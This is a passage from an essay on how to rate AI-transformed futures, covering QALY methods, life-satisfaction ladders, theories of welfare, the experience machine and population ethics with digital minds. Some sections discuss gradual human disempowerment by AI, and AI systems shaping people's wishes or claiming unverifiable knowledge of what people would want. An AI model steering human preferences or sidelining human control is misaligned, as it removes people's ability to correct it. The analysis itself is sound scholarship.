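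A life barely worth living sets the zero for one person rather than for a whole future. Sotala and Gloor's sum, with +1 for a happy life and −1 for an unhappy one, implies a zero of this kind, because a life whose good and bad cancel out adds nothing. To score a whole civilisation, the rater also has to decide whether a barely good life makes the world better. On critical-level views, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive level, and subtracts value if its welfare is below it. If the critical level is 10 and a hundred billion people each have a welfare of 4, simple addition gives plus 400 billion, but a critical-level view gives minus 600 billion. The same mildly pleasant world is therefore better than extinction on the first view and worse on the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on a critical-level view even a future full of happy beings could have negative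 value if their lives were very short.

For most decisions about superintelligence, extinction seems the most useful of these zero points, because it is one of the outcomes people are weighing and its definition doesn't change from year to year. But extinction isn't inherently neutral. Many people consider it a catastrophe, and setting it at zero can make it look like a matter of indifference.

### How health economists handled states worse than death

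In Bostrom's simple calculation of remaining life expectancy, immediate death is zero and every further year is a gain, even a year of torment. Health economists dealt with this problem decades ago by weighting each year by its quality. They compare medical treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, and being dead counts as 0.

*Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) traces the accidental history of that zero. An influential index from 1970 measured how well people could carry out daily activities and counted death as a complete loss of function, so nothing could score below it. Two years later, Torrance and colleagues kept death at zero, called the choice arbitrary and convenient, and mentioned that some fates might be worse, which left the scale with values below zero and no lower limit.

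One way to fill in the rest of the scale was the standard gamble, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method applied to health. People had trouble with the probabilities, so Torrance and colleagues devised the time trade-off, in which respondents give up years of life instead. A respondent imagines ten years in some poor state of health, followed by death. She then says how many years in full health would be just as good. If she says six, the poor state scores 6/10, or 0.6.

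This doesn't work if she would rather be dead than in that state. A large British survey in the 1990s, the Measurement and Valuation of Health study, gave such people a different choice. They could die immediately, or live for ten years, starting in the bad state and ending with *x* years in full health. The interviewer varied *x* until the respondent was indifferent between the two. Being dead scores 0, so the bad years and the healthy years must cancel out: (10 − *x*) × *v* + *x* × 1 = 0, which gives *v* = −*x*/(10 − *x*). This is the gamble formula with the share of time in the bad state in place of the probability *q*. If she needs five healthy years to make up for five bad ones, the state scores −1.

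The lowest possible score depended on the size of the time steps the interviewers used. Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya explain in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead* (2008) that the survey moved in steps of three months, so the worst answer it could record was nine years and nine months of full health to compensate for three months in the bad state, or −9.75/0.25 = −39. Steps of a year would have given a minimum of −9, and steps of a month −119. Someone who refused to spend any time in the state implied that it was infinitely bad, and one such answer would make the sample's average minus infinity.

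Even finite scores can dominate an average. If 99 people score a state at 0.2 and one scores it at −39, the mean is −0.19, and the state counts as worse than death although 99% of the sample rated it better than death. Researchers responded by limiting negative scores to the range from 0 to −1. The British study replaced each negative score *v* with *v*/(1 − *v*), which equals −*x*/10. Other researchers have divided negative scores by the magnitude of the lowest possible score, or counted everything below −1 as −1.

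| Healthy years needed, out of ten | Original score | *v*/(1 − *v*) | Divided by 39 | Cut off at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.006 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.026 | −1 |
| 9 | −9 | −0.9 | −0.23 | −1 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 | −1 |

Lamers (2007) compared these three methods in *The transformation of utilities for health states worse than death* and concluded that the choice between them is arbitrary and changes the resulting values. Statistical models made the smallest errors after the division and the largest after the cut-off. That is weak evidence for dividing, since dividing by 39 shrinks the negative scores and so tends to shrink the errors too. Lamers also suggested that researchers consider using medians, which a few extreme answers can't change much.

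Rescaling also changes what people said. The respondent who needed five healthy years to cancel five bad ones judged that ten-year life to be no better or worse than being dead. After rescaling, each bad year counts for −0.5 and each good year still counts for 1, so the same life is worth 2.5 good years. Tilling and colleagues see no obvious reason for a floor of −1, because a year of extreme pain might well be bad enough to cancel two good years. They also cite researchers who argued for a floor of −0.25 because they believed nobody could experience a state as bad as −1.

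Dolan's *Modelling valuations for health states* (1997) used the direct valuations of 42 states by a representative British sample to estimate values for all 243 states that a standard health questionnaire, the EQ-5D, could then describe. But most researchers used the time trade-off in a form that couldn't produce negative values. Tilling and colleagues reviewed 369 studies and found that 90% assumed every state was better than being dead. The AI surveys similarly have no answer worse than extinction.

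The EuroQol Group, which develops the EQ-5D, later adopted a method that makes rescaling unnecessary, described in *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work* (Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019). It scores states better than dead as before. For a state worse than dead, the respondent compares *x* years in full health with ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state. When she is indifferent between the two, *x* = 10 + 10*v*, so the state's score *v* is (*x* − 10)/10. If she would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, *x* is 0 and the score is −1.

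The floor of −1 therefore comes from the ten healthy years she has to trade. With twenty, she could have gone down to −2. Sampson and colleagues report that researchers who used this method to value health states for England treated a score of −1 as −1 or worse. This seems the most honest of the repairs, because it records that the respondent ran out of years to give up, without guessing how much further she would have gone.

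An earlier version offered the extra healthy years for every state. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* reports that the framing of the question then badly affected people's answers, which were also inconsistent, so the Group kept the extra years only for states worse than dead. Still, Stolk and colleagues report that in the first studies some interviewers never explained the part about states worse than dead and recorded no negative scores. Roughly a fifth of respondents scored some milder state below the worst state the questionnaire can describe. Training and monitoring the interviewers helped a great deal. These people were judging familiar things like pain and immobility in face-to-face interviews, and they seem unlikely to do better with galaxies of digital minds.

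Sampson and colleagues want to remove death from these exercises. A treatment's benefit is the difference between two health states, and differences don't depend on where zero is. People's answers about death also reflect other things, such as religion and views on euthanasia. The alternatives they discuss include the worst health state imaginable, unconsciousness, sleep, and "a state as bad as being dead". In small studies that used the last of these, more people gave usable answers, because many refuse to put a value on being dead.

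Their argument applies only partly to futures. A doctor choosing between two treatments for a living patient may never need to know whether the patient would be better off dead, but someone choosing between a risk of extinction and a risk of permanent tyranny needs to know which is worse and by how much. So extinction has to be somewhere on the scale, though it needn't be at zero. Researchers could still use the indirect question in a survey, asking people to describe a future exactly as bad as extinction.

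The anchors named in such a survey would probably also influence the answers, whereas converting the answers to different anchors afterwards is only arithmetic. Sampson and colleagues cite one study in which values rose when researchers replaced death with descriptions of poor health as an anchor, and a pilot in which values fell when researchers removed death. Respondents also rate few states just above or just below zero. Tilling and colleagues suggest that asking people early on whether a state is worse than death may make them exaggerate how much they dislike it. Asking whether a future is worse than extinction could have the same effect.

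### A ladder whose ends each person defines

The best-known scale for how well people's lives are going involves neither gambles nor death. The psychologist Hadley Cantril introduced it in the 1960s, and the Gallup World Poll uses a version of it. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible life for them, and say which step they stand on now. The question is quick and doesn't impose anyone else's idea of a good life.

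But nobody else knows what the respondent has put at either end. Sampson and colleagues worry that if the worst imaginable health state is used as an anchor, people may imagine it differently in ways researchers can't see, so averaging their answers may treat some of them unfairly. Comparisons over time also require both ends to stay the same, and superintelligence could change both a lot.

Suppose that on some fixed scale the worst life a woman can imagine is worth 0, the best is worth 100 and her own is worth 70, so she rates it 7 out of 10. Superintelligence then doubles the value of her life to 140, but it also shows her that a life worth 200 is possible, perhaps one that lasts for centuries. She answers 7 again, and a pollster concludes that nothing has improved. If her own life had stayed at 70, she would have answered 3.5 and the pollster would have reported a large decline. If she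 also learns that a machine could keep someone in torment worth −1,800, her answer rises to 9.7, because her life of 140 is now 97% of the way from the worst life she can imagine to the best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar shift in how people think about ideal societies. A wonderful future seems one or two improvements away, but once people had those improvements, they would get used to them and notice how much was still missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn of the opposite, that future people might engineer their own preferences, or their children's, to make mediocre circumstances highly satisfying. In comfortable dependence, everybody might answer 9 or 10. Those answers wouldn't show whether life had improved, whether people had forgotten what else was possible, or whether the AI systems had adjusted what people wanted.

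Pollsters could reduce the problem by asking people, before and after, to place the same few described lives on the ladder, such as that of a healthy schoolteacher in 2026 with a secure income and close friends. If her life's rating drops from 8 to 3, the ladder has probably stretched, although people may also have changed their minds about what makes a life good. No version of the question can rate extinction, because nobody would be left to answer it.

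## What makes a life good when machines do everything better

Someone who answers 9 on the ladder is satisfied with her life, but her life may still not be going well unless satisfaction is all there is to a good life. Philosophers have tested that idea on imaginary cases, such as a machine that gives people any experience they like, and superintelligence could make some of those cases real.

### Three accounts of welfare

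The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes what is good for a person in itself from what is good only as a means to something else. Money is useful because of what it buys, and some of what it buys is also only a means. Theories of welfare disagree about which things are good in themselves.

Philosophers usually sort accounts of what makes a life good into three types that Derek Parfit described in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his definitions. On hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil their desires over their whole life. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want.

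The simplest hedonism is Jeremy Bentham's, in which a pleasure counts for more the longer and more intense it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests this view by imagining a soul waiting in heaven, who can choose either eighty years of very fulfilling human life or the faint pleasures of a barely sentient oyster for as long as the soul likes. If Bentham was right, the oyster's life is better once it is long enough. Many people would refuse the oyster's life however long it lasted. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, and that people who have experienced both kinds should judge which are better. Critics reply that if reading Shakespeare is better because it is nobler, then pleasure isn't the only thing that counts.

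Desire theories became popular with welfare economics, because economists can observe what people choose but can't easily measure how much pleasure they feel. However, simply counting fulfilled desires gives strange results. Parfit imagined a free, unlimited drug that brings no pleasure but causes a powerful desire for another dose every morning, and severe suffering if the dose doesn't come. An addict fulfils a strong desire every day, yet nobody has a reason to start taking the drug. One way to avoid this problem is to give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, since most people don't want to be addicts. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction theories* argues that the view, popular among social scientists, that welfare is satisfaction with one's life is really this desire theory. If so, a satisfied answer on the ladder establishes how well someone's life is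 going only if that theory is true.

Objective lists commonly include knowledge, friendship, achievement, autonomy and the appreciation of beauty. Some philosophers think these goods belong together because they develop human nature, and others think each is good for people in its own way. Critics usually complain that such lists are elitist, since they imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. Hybrid theories avoid this by counting an item only if the person also enjoys or wants it.

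The disagreement makes little practical difference today. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that money, education and health improve people's lives on all three accounts, and that the objective goods people say they want mostly make them feel better too. They think this could change, because an advanced civilisation could create beings who live in bliss without knowledge, friends or beauty, or beings who get everything they want and feel very little.

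The same could happen to humans if technology let them change their own brains. Someone could take a drug that produces the joy of friendship and stop seeing her friends. People would then lose a great deal by acting on the wrong account of welfare. If welfare requires knowledge or growth, a future filled with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines" would lack nearly everything worth having. But if only experience matters, people who choose a future of striving, learning and love will have wasted resources that could have supported far more bliss.

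### Two contented futures

Common-sense utopia does very well for the people in it on all three accounts. A hedonist would rate it highly because everyone is so happy, though she might add that engineered bliss would feel even better.

A desire theorist would approve because people are free to live almost as they like. Some wishes still go unfulfilled. Two singers can't both be the most admired in the world, and a devout person who wants everyone to share her faith won't get that in a society that lets people choose their own.

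Common-sense utopia clearly includes friendship, beauty and autonomy, which all belong on an objective list of what makes a life go well. Achievement is less certain, because science advances but the description leaves open whether people or machines make the discoveries. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs.

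The three accounts agree less about comfortable dependence:

- Hedonists would rate it as good. It falls short of common-sense utopia only as far as contentment is milder than great happiness. If people felt equally happy in both, their lives would be equally good, whoever made the decisions.
- For desire theorists, the rating depends on what people want. If they want good government and don't care who provides it, they have it. If they want to run their own affairs, they are missing something important. This is true even if they believe that they are in charge, because a desire to govern isn't fulfilled by the mistaken belief that one governs.
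- On an objective list, the rating is mixed. Friendship and beauty are available, and so is knowledge for anyone who looks for it. But people have no autonomy in anything important, and in the domestic version an AI even chooses their jobs and partners. Their lives are probably still worth living, which would put this future above extinction but well below common-sense utopia.

A hybrid theorist also has to decide which desires count. If an item on the list benefits only people who actually want it, and the people in comfortable dependence don't want to govern themselves, then they lose nothing by having no say. Some hybrid theorists instead ask what people would want if they were rational and well informed. On that version, having no say may be a serious loss, but someone has to work out what these people would want.

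### Purpose without necessary work

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology is as advanced as it can get and society is well governed. In the milder case, "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, and people live like healthy, wealthy pensioners, spending their time gardening, exercising, studying and raising children. In "deep redundancy", even these activities have lost their practical point, because technology gets better results with less effort. A drug gives the benefits of exercise, a device puts knowledge straight into the brain, and a robot cares for a baby better than its parents could.

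Bostrom's answer has five parts. The first is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily when they discuss utopia. The second is experience that is rich as well as pleasant, such as contemplating beauty or important truths. The third is doing things for their own sake. Fourth, people can set themselves artificial goals that only their own effort can achieve, such as reaching a summit on foot, where a helicopter would be no help. Fifth, they can find purposes in culture and in other people. For example, a machine can't keep your promise to do something in person, and a friend who wants something you made yourself won't be satisfied by a better one from a factory.

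Which of these a good life needs depends on the account of welfare. For a hedonist, the first could be enough. Someone who counts achievement as a good in itself also needs the goals, and has to decide whether overcoming an invented difficulty is worth as much as curing a disease.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that work is bad for most people and getting worse, so they should welcome its automation. But he thinks automation in the rest of daily life threatens human flourishing. It weakens the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, and makes the world harder for them to understand. It also competes for their attention, limits their autonomy and turns them from agents into passive recipients.

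Danaher compares two responses to machines outperforming people. In a "cyborg utopia", people upgrade their bodies and minds so that they remain useful alongside machines. He sees attractions in this, but it could prolong the competitive working life that he wants people to escape, and much of the technology is a long way off. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and invented worlds, with or without computers, where little of practical importance is at stake. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles and thought that people with every need provided for would spend their time playing games.

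Chess offers some evidence that people can still value an activity that machines do better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still devote their lives to the game. But other things in chess players' lives still depend on human effort, including their children's upbringing and, for professionals, their income. Nobody has yet lived in a society in which every difficulty is optional. Retirement and inherited wealth are the nearest comparisons, and they resemble shallow redundancy, in which people don't need to work for a living but still need to do other things for themselves.

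### Having a say

Games, friendships and promises would be just as available in comfortable dependence as in common-sense utopia, so people need not have less purpose there. But they would certainly lack influence over their society.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain how people could lose influence over society without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them by voting, buying and striking, and partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and mostly obey the law voluntarily. If machines did the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies and would have little reason to keep their citizens represented. Firms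 that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that didn't.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that arguments like this one assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while humans gradually lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because a society disrupted by automation might stop funding AI or turn against it.

If it does happen, people could at worst struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that no longer produces for them. The milder form, which *Gradual Disempowerment* calls "relative disempowerment", is close to comfortable dependence. People stay rich because they own capital or receive government payments, while most of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. Kulveit and his co-authors call this an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. They are less sure about culture. They picture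 people with AI friends, advisers and therapists, enjoying AI-made entertainment, and concede that this is "not obviously bad in and of itself". They worry that people could no longer correct the culture if it became harmful.

That worry concerns control as protection, and it should trouble a hedonist as much as anyone, because people who can't change their government depend entirely on its continuing to treat them well. They might not notice that they had lost control, since elections might go on as usual. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that formal authority could persist after effective influence had gone.

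Control may also be part of a good life, but there is a reasonable case that good care could make up for its loss. Patients and airline passengers regularly hand over control and are better off for it. An ordinary citizen of a large democracy already has almost no influence over it. Her vote will probably never decide an election, but few people would say that her life goes badly for that reason. If AI systems gave her better health, more time with her friends and a wiser government, she would seem to gain far more than she gave up.

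But patients can discharge themselves, and passengers' dependence ends when they arrive. A single citizen has little influence, but she and her neighbours can change course together if enough of them agree, which nobody can do in comfortable dependence. How much that matters for welfare depends on whether autonomy is one good among several, so that enough health and friendship could make up for its loss, or a condition that other goods must meet before they fully count. On the second view, even an excellent career could be worth little to a person who had no part in choosing it.

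The size of the loss also depends on what people hand over. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, treats people as disempowered when they see their situation inaccurately, make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Losing a skill counts only if people needed it to see accurately, judge by their own values, or act on them. By that standard, letting an AI file their taxes doesn't disempower people, but letting it decide what matters in life does, however good its intentions. In the extreme, they would become "substrates" through which AI lives. Comfortable dependence would therefore be much better if AI systems pursued aims that people had formed for themselves than if the systems also supplied the aims.

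The case for care assumes that the care will last. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AI systems trained on human writing might keep enough goodwill to look after humanity if doing so took very few resources, much as people would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it safely and with almost no resources. If the systems could also stop their values from drifting, the goodwill might last indefinitely. That makes survival and decent treatment plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a flourishing life, which could take more resources. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* is less hopeful. Its author had still not heard of an especially plausible path to a future in which AI can do what humans do and human interests are respected, and described the best plan so far as asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights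 hold.

### Contact with reality

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted for the rest of their lives, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. They would not know they were attached to it. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. If he was right, hedonism is false. Desire theorists can explain the mistake, since someone who wanted to write a novel and only seemed to write one hasn't got what she wanted.

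Hedonists can accept that most people would refuse to enter the experience machine and still deny that the refusal shows what is good for them. Their best reply, outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people who constantly pursue pleasure tend to miss it, whereas people who care about novels or friends for their own sake enjoy them more. A hedonist would therefore expect people to value real achievements, and can explain their dislike of the machine without conceding that reality is good in itself.

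Felipe De Brigard's 2010 study *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* tested whether people might refuse to enter an experience machine because they prefer the life they already have. He told students that they had been living in such a machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to disconnect. When he gave no details of their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, and when he told them that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half did. Nearly all of them should have left in every case if reality mattered to them above everything else, though the half who turned down the life in Monaco suggests that pleasure wasn't all that mattered either.

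These answers may not be judgments about welfare. A student might stay for the sake of her family, even after learning that they are part of the simulation. In 2014 Dan Weijers gave Nozick's original case to a group of students, and 84% refused to connect. But some gave reasons Nozick had meant to exclude, such as fear of a breakdown or duties to other people. Weijers then asked what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. People were roughly evenly divided when they had less at stake themselves and no familiar life to defend.

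In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, fewer than a third of respondents said they would connect to the experience machine, about half would take a pill with similar effects, and nearly nine in ten would take a pill that improved their general functioning. People seem much more willing to change how they feel if they can stay in the world with everyone else.

The experiments weaken Nozick's case but don't refute it. If many of the people who refuse to enter the machine would also stay in one they already lived in, their refusal is poor evidence that contact with reality is part of welfare. But their preference isn't worthless just because it is partly a preference for the familiar.

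People living in comfortable dependence are out of touch with reality if they don't know who is in charge, as under Tegmark's "protector god". AI companions raise a similar problem. Someone may love a companion that feels nothing for her, and a hedonist would see no loss as long as she is happy. On an objective-list view, she may lack friendship altogether, because friendship plausibly needs two people who care about each other.

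### Whose judgement counts

A future could be rated differently by people today, by its inhabitants and by people who have reflected for a long time. The inhabitants have an advantage because they know what it is like to live there. For example, someone who has never used an AI companion can only guess how good its company is.

But their approval may be weak evidence, because preferences adapt to what is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave the monastery to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of those lives, so he chooses to stay, although he might be better off outside. A child born into comfortable dependence might be equally content with the only arrangement she knows. *When Autonomy Breaks* notes that people once used such contentment to argue for slavery, claiming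 that there was no reason to free a slave who could be happy without autonomy.

Members' approval of their society would be even weaker evidence that it is good for them if whoever runs it could shape their wishes. Suppose an outsider thinks a society is as likely to be good for its members as bad. If members approve in 90% of good societies and 30% of bad ones, learning that they approve raises the probability that theirs is good from 50% to 75%. If shaping their wishes raised those approval rates to 99% and 98%, learning that they approve would raise the probability only to 50.3%.

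This objection has force for people who accept an objective list of what makes a life good, or who think that only informed desires count. It doesn't work against the simplest desire theory. On that theory, fulfilling a desire makes someone's life better wherever the desire came from, so engineered desires count in full. A hedonist might distrust what engineered people say about their lives, but has no complaint if they feel as good as they say.

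If people are free to leave a society but stay, or come back after a few years elsewhere, that is normally some evidence that life there is good. Designers could remove this check. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the EA Forum, notes that someone could engineer digital minds never to want to leave, however badly their lives were going.

By Mill's rule, the better judges are people who have experienced both kinds of life. In a future of comfortable dependence, they would be the generation that remembers governing itself. If they still preferred the new arrangement decades later, and nobody had tampered with their wishes, their approval would be much stronger evidence than their grandchildren's. Even they might be biased towards whichever life they were used to, as De Brigard's students seem to have been.

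People today can't claim to be neutral either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) notes that the modern Western view of freedom as a central source of human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past cultures. Critics who discount the inhabitants' approval because their culture taught them to be content are open to the same objection, since the critics' own culture taught them to prize independence.

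One alternative is to ask what people would think after long reflection, with better information. This standard is attractive, but nobody can apply it yet. Reflective people might disagree forever, or agree on something that seems absurd. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician, fully informed about her options, who wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some people accept that this is the best life for her, and others conclude that even a well-informed person can fail to want what is good. An AI could also claim to know what humans would want after reflection, and humans would have trouble checking the claim.

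Defenders of the inhabitants reply that overruling contented people is paternalism. Someone who tells a billion happy people that their lives are lacking, with only a philosopher's list of what makes a life good as evidence, has a lot to justify. Dismissing their approval because of what shaped their wishes is also dangerously easy, since everyone's wishes are shaped by something.

But a low rating doesn't entitle anyone to interfere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person can hold a demanding view of what makes a life good and also a strictly liberal view that nobody may force it on others. Critics can therefore think that people in comfortable dependence are missing something and still leave them alone. People today who choose a different future also aren't overruling those who would live in comfortable dependence, because they haven't been born. The charge of paternalism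 is much stronger against a proposal to take the arrangement away from people who already live in it and want to keep it.

### What recent visions take for granted

People who describe good futures seldom say which account of welfare they hold, but it often shows in what they are willing to give up. In *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026), Jakub Growiec imagines superintelligence leaving humans free to decide matters it cares less about, then gradually narrowing that freedom. He then asks whether the change might benefit humanity in the end, and what goals a superintelligence would need to guarantee a good future. His first question treats control as something humans could lose and still do well, a possibility that anyone who thinks self-government is indispensable to a good life would already reject.

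*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes measuring the benefits of AI by several dimensions of human flourishing alongside financial returns. This comes closest to an objective list, though it lets societies decide democratically what flourishing means to them. It therefore relies on the judgement of the people who decide, and AI may already have changed what they want.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* groups other proposals from recent years and stresses that many of them could be combined. But the proposals imply different answers about whether comfortable dependence is good.

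| Vision | What it assumes about a good life | Comfortable dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance makes cooperation pay | People care more about what they have than about having more than others | Good for people who are satisfied with plenty |
| Liberal pluralism | Nobody may impose an idea of the good life, however wise they are | Acceptable only if people choose it and can leave |
| Bargain with AI successors | A limited share of the universe is enough for humans to flourish | Acceptable if humans can secure nothing better |
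| AI works out what people would want on reflection | Considered wishes count for more than present ones | Good if people would endorse it after reflection |
| Biotechnology replaces suffering with degrees of bliss | Good experience matters most | Good, though contentment is less than bliss |
| Humans keep making the decisions | Agency is part of welfare | Worse than self-government, even with well-meaning AI |

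Humans might lose all influence over most of the universe and still govern themselves within their own share of it. This complicates the bargain, because their society then wouldn't be one of comfortable dependence. The survey finds that most visions are vague about whether humans go on making meaningful decisions, become protected beneficiaries of smarter systems or disappear altogether.

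## How goods and bads are added up

To score a whole future, someone who has settled what makes a single life good must also decide whether a large population is better than a small one, and how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of misery.

### More people or happier people

Philosophers have proposed several rules for comparing populations of different sizes. Hilary Greaves writes the main ones as formulas in *Population axiology*. Here *N* is the number of people who ever live and *Q* is their average welfare. Zero welfare is the threshold at which a life becomes worth living.

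- On the total view, the value of a population is *N* × *Q*, so twice as many equally happy people are twice as good.
- On a critical-level view, it is *N* × (*Q* − *α*), where *α* is the level that a life has to exceed to add value.
- On a variable-value view, the value is *Q* × *g*(*N*), where *g* rises with the number of people but ever more slowly, and never passes a ceiling. Extra people matter a lot in a small population. In a very large one, almost nothing matters except the average.

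Suppose everybody in common-sense utopia has a welfare of 100. Two other civilisations have ten thousand times as many people, a million billion each. In one, people are fairly happy, with a welfare of 20, and in the other, their lives are only mildly good, at 5. The table compares one generation of each, using a critical level of 10 and *g*(*N*) = *N*/(*N* + 10 billion).

| View | Common-sense utopia | Larger civilisation, welfare 20 | Larger civilisation, welfare 5 |
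|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 trillion | 20,000 trillion | 5,000 trillion |
| Critical-level | 9 trillion | 10,000 trillion | −5,000 trillion |
| Variable-value | 91 | 20 | 5 |

Each row has its own unit, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. Common-sense utopia is by far the worst of the three on the total view and by far the best on the variable-value view. On the critical-level view, it is worse than the fairly happy civilisation. The mildly happy civilisation is much worse than extinction on this view, even though everyone in it has a life worth living.

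Each rule also has consequences that most people dislike. The total view implies that for any wonderful future, there is a better one in which no life is more than barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, a future with just over 10 trillion people, each with a welfare of 1, would be better than common-sense utopia.

A critical level of 10 prevents this, because lives at 1 count against a future however many there are. But just over 9 trillion people with a welfare of 11 would still rank above common-sense utopia. This is easier to accept if a life at the critical level is quite good, which is a reason to set the level high. However, a high level makes another problem worse. With the level at 10, adding 23 people at 5 lowers the total by 115, and adding one person in torment at −100 lowers it by 110, so it would be better to add the person in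 torment. With the level at 50, adding just four people at 5 would be worse than adding the person in torment. Greaves calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

The variable-value view can also rank adding people with positive welfare as worse than adding people with negative welfare. If another hundred billion people with a welfare of 50 joined common-sense utopia, its score would fall from 91 to 71, because they would pull down the average. If a billion people with a welfare of −100 joined instead, it would fall only to 89.

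Greaves describes a series of theorems proving that no rule can meet every condition that seems obviously right, so these problems don't come from careless design. She concludes that choosing a rule means choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

A rater who can't choose between the rules could weight each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favours whatever is best on the total and critical-level views, even if she thinks both are unlikely. If she puts the table's total and variable-value views on a common scale, chosen so that they agree about very small populations, the fairly happy civilisation's lead on the total view is about 28,000 times as large as common-sense utopia's lead on the variable-value view. If she takes only those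 two views seriously, a chance of roughly one in 28,000 that the total view is right is enough for the method to favour the fairly happy civilisation.

That result depends heavily on the common scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill show that matching the scales of moral views differently can reverse which option is best. The method also helps less with the mildly happy civilisation. That civilisation scores about as far above common-sense utopia on the total view as it does below it on the critical-level view, so if those two views share a unit, she still has to judge which is more likely to be right.

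### The same future with and without digital minds

If we added a million billion digital minds, each with a welfare of −50, to common-sense utopia and left its humans unchanged, the humans would still be very happy. They might not know that the digital minds can suffer.

If only humans count, the total is still plus 10 trillion. If the digital minds count equally, it is minus 49,990 trillion. The critical-level and variable-value views also put this future far below extinction once digital minds count, so all three rules agree that it is worse than extinction, even though the choice between them made a large difference for the larger civilisations.

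A rater can judge this future to be bad without giving digital minds the same weight as humans. The humans' happiness and the digital minds' suffering cancel out if each digital mind counts for one five-thousandth of a human. With 10<sup>25</sup> digital minds, the number a single star might support, the break-even weight would be about one fifty-trillionth. To rate this future as good, a rater therefore needs to be almost certain that digital minds can't suffer or that their suffering doesn't matter; a vague sense that they matter less than people isn't enough.

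On the total view, enough happy humans could outweigh this suffering. A future with the million billion suffering minds and slightly more than 50,010 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than common-sense utopia. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Ajantaival (2022) notes that it is a problem for views on which enough independent goods can offset independent bads, and he defends "minimalist" views that reject such offsetting. Minimalist views also have a serious drawback. If no good ever makes up for an unrelated bad, no future can score higher than one with nothing bad in it, and common-sense utopia can at best tie with an empty world.

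An example about one person makes the intuition behind minimalism easier to see. In *Combining Good and Bad*, Frugé imagines someone drinking coffee that tastes good but burns her tongue. If the taste is worth +3 and the burn −7, the moment is worth −4 overall. Yet the taste is no less good, and the burn hurts no less. Frugé concludes that the overall value is a separate kind of value, which depends on the good and the bad but leaves both unchanged. In the same way, a positive total for a civilisation doesn't make the suffering of any digital mind less bad. The digital minds also get nothing from the humans' happiness, whereas the coffee drinker at least gets to enjoy the taste.

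Digital minds can change a rating even if none of them suffers. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a society in which humans own digital minds as they own software today. The minds might have decent lives and still be far worse off than they could have been. If they greatly outnumber humans, that would waste most of the future's potential. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoy their work. If death is bad in itself, switching them off might be a loss on an enormous scale. But giving them full rights could also be bad on some views. A digital population that grew faster than the human one would soon have most of the votes, and someone who thinks human values are distinctively important might conclude that almost everything worthwhile had been lost.

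### When one failure costs most of the value

Adding up lives assumes that a lot of one good can make up for a lack of another. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product of different goods than a sum. A civilisation of happy, free clones might be far from ideal because it has no variety, and one with a great variety of happy drones might be just as far from ideal because they aren't free.

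In Moorhouse and MacAskill's simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average product halves with every factor added. With five factors, the average is 1/32, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score no higher than about 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, where the product is about 0.64. A mostly-great future needs half of that, and only about one future in 160 reaches it.

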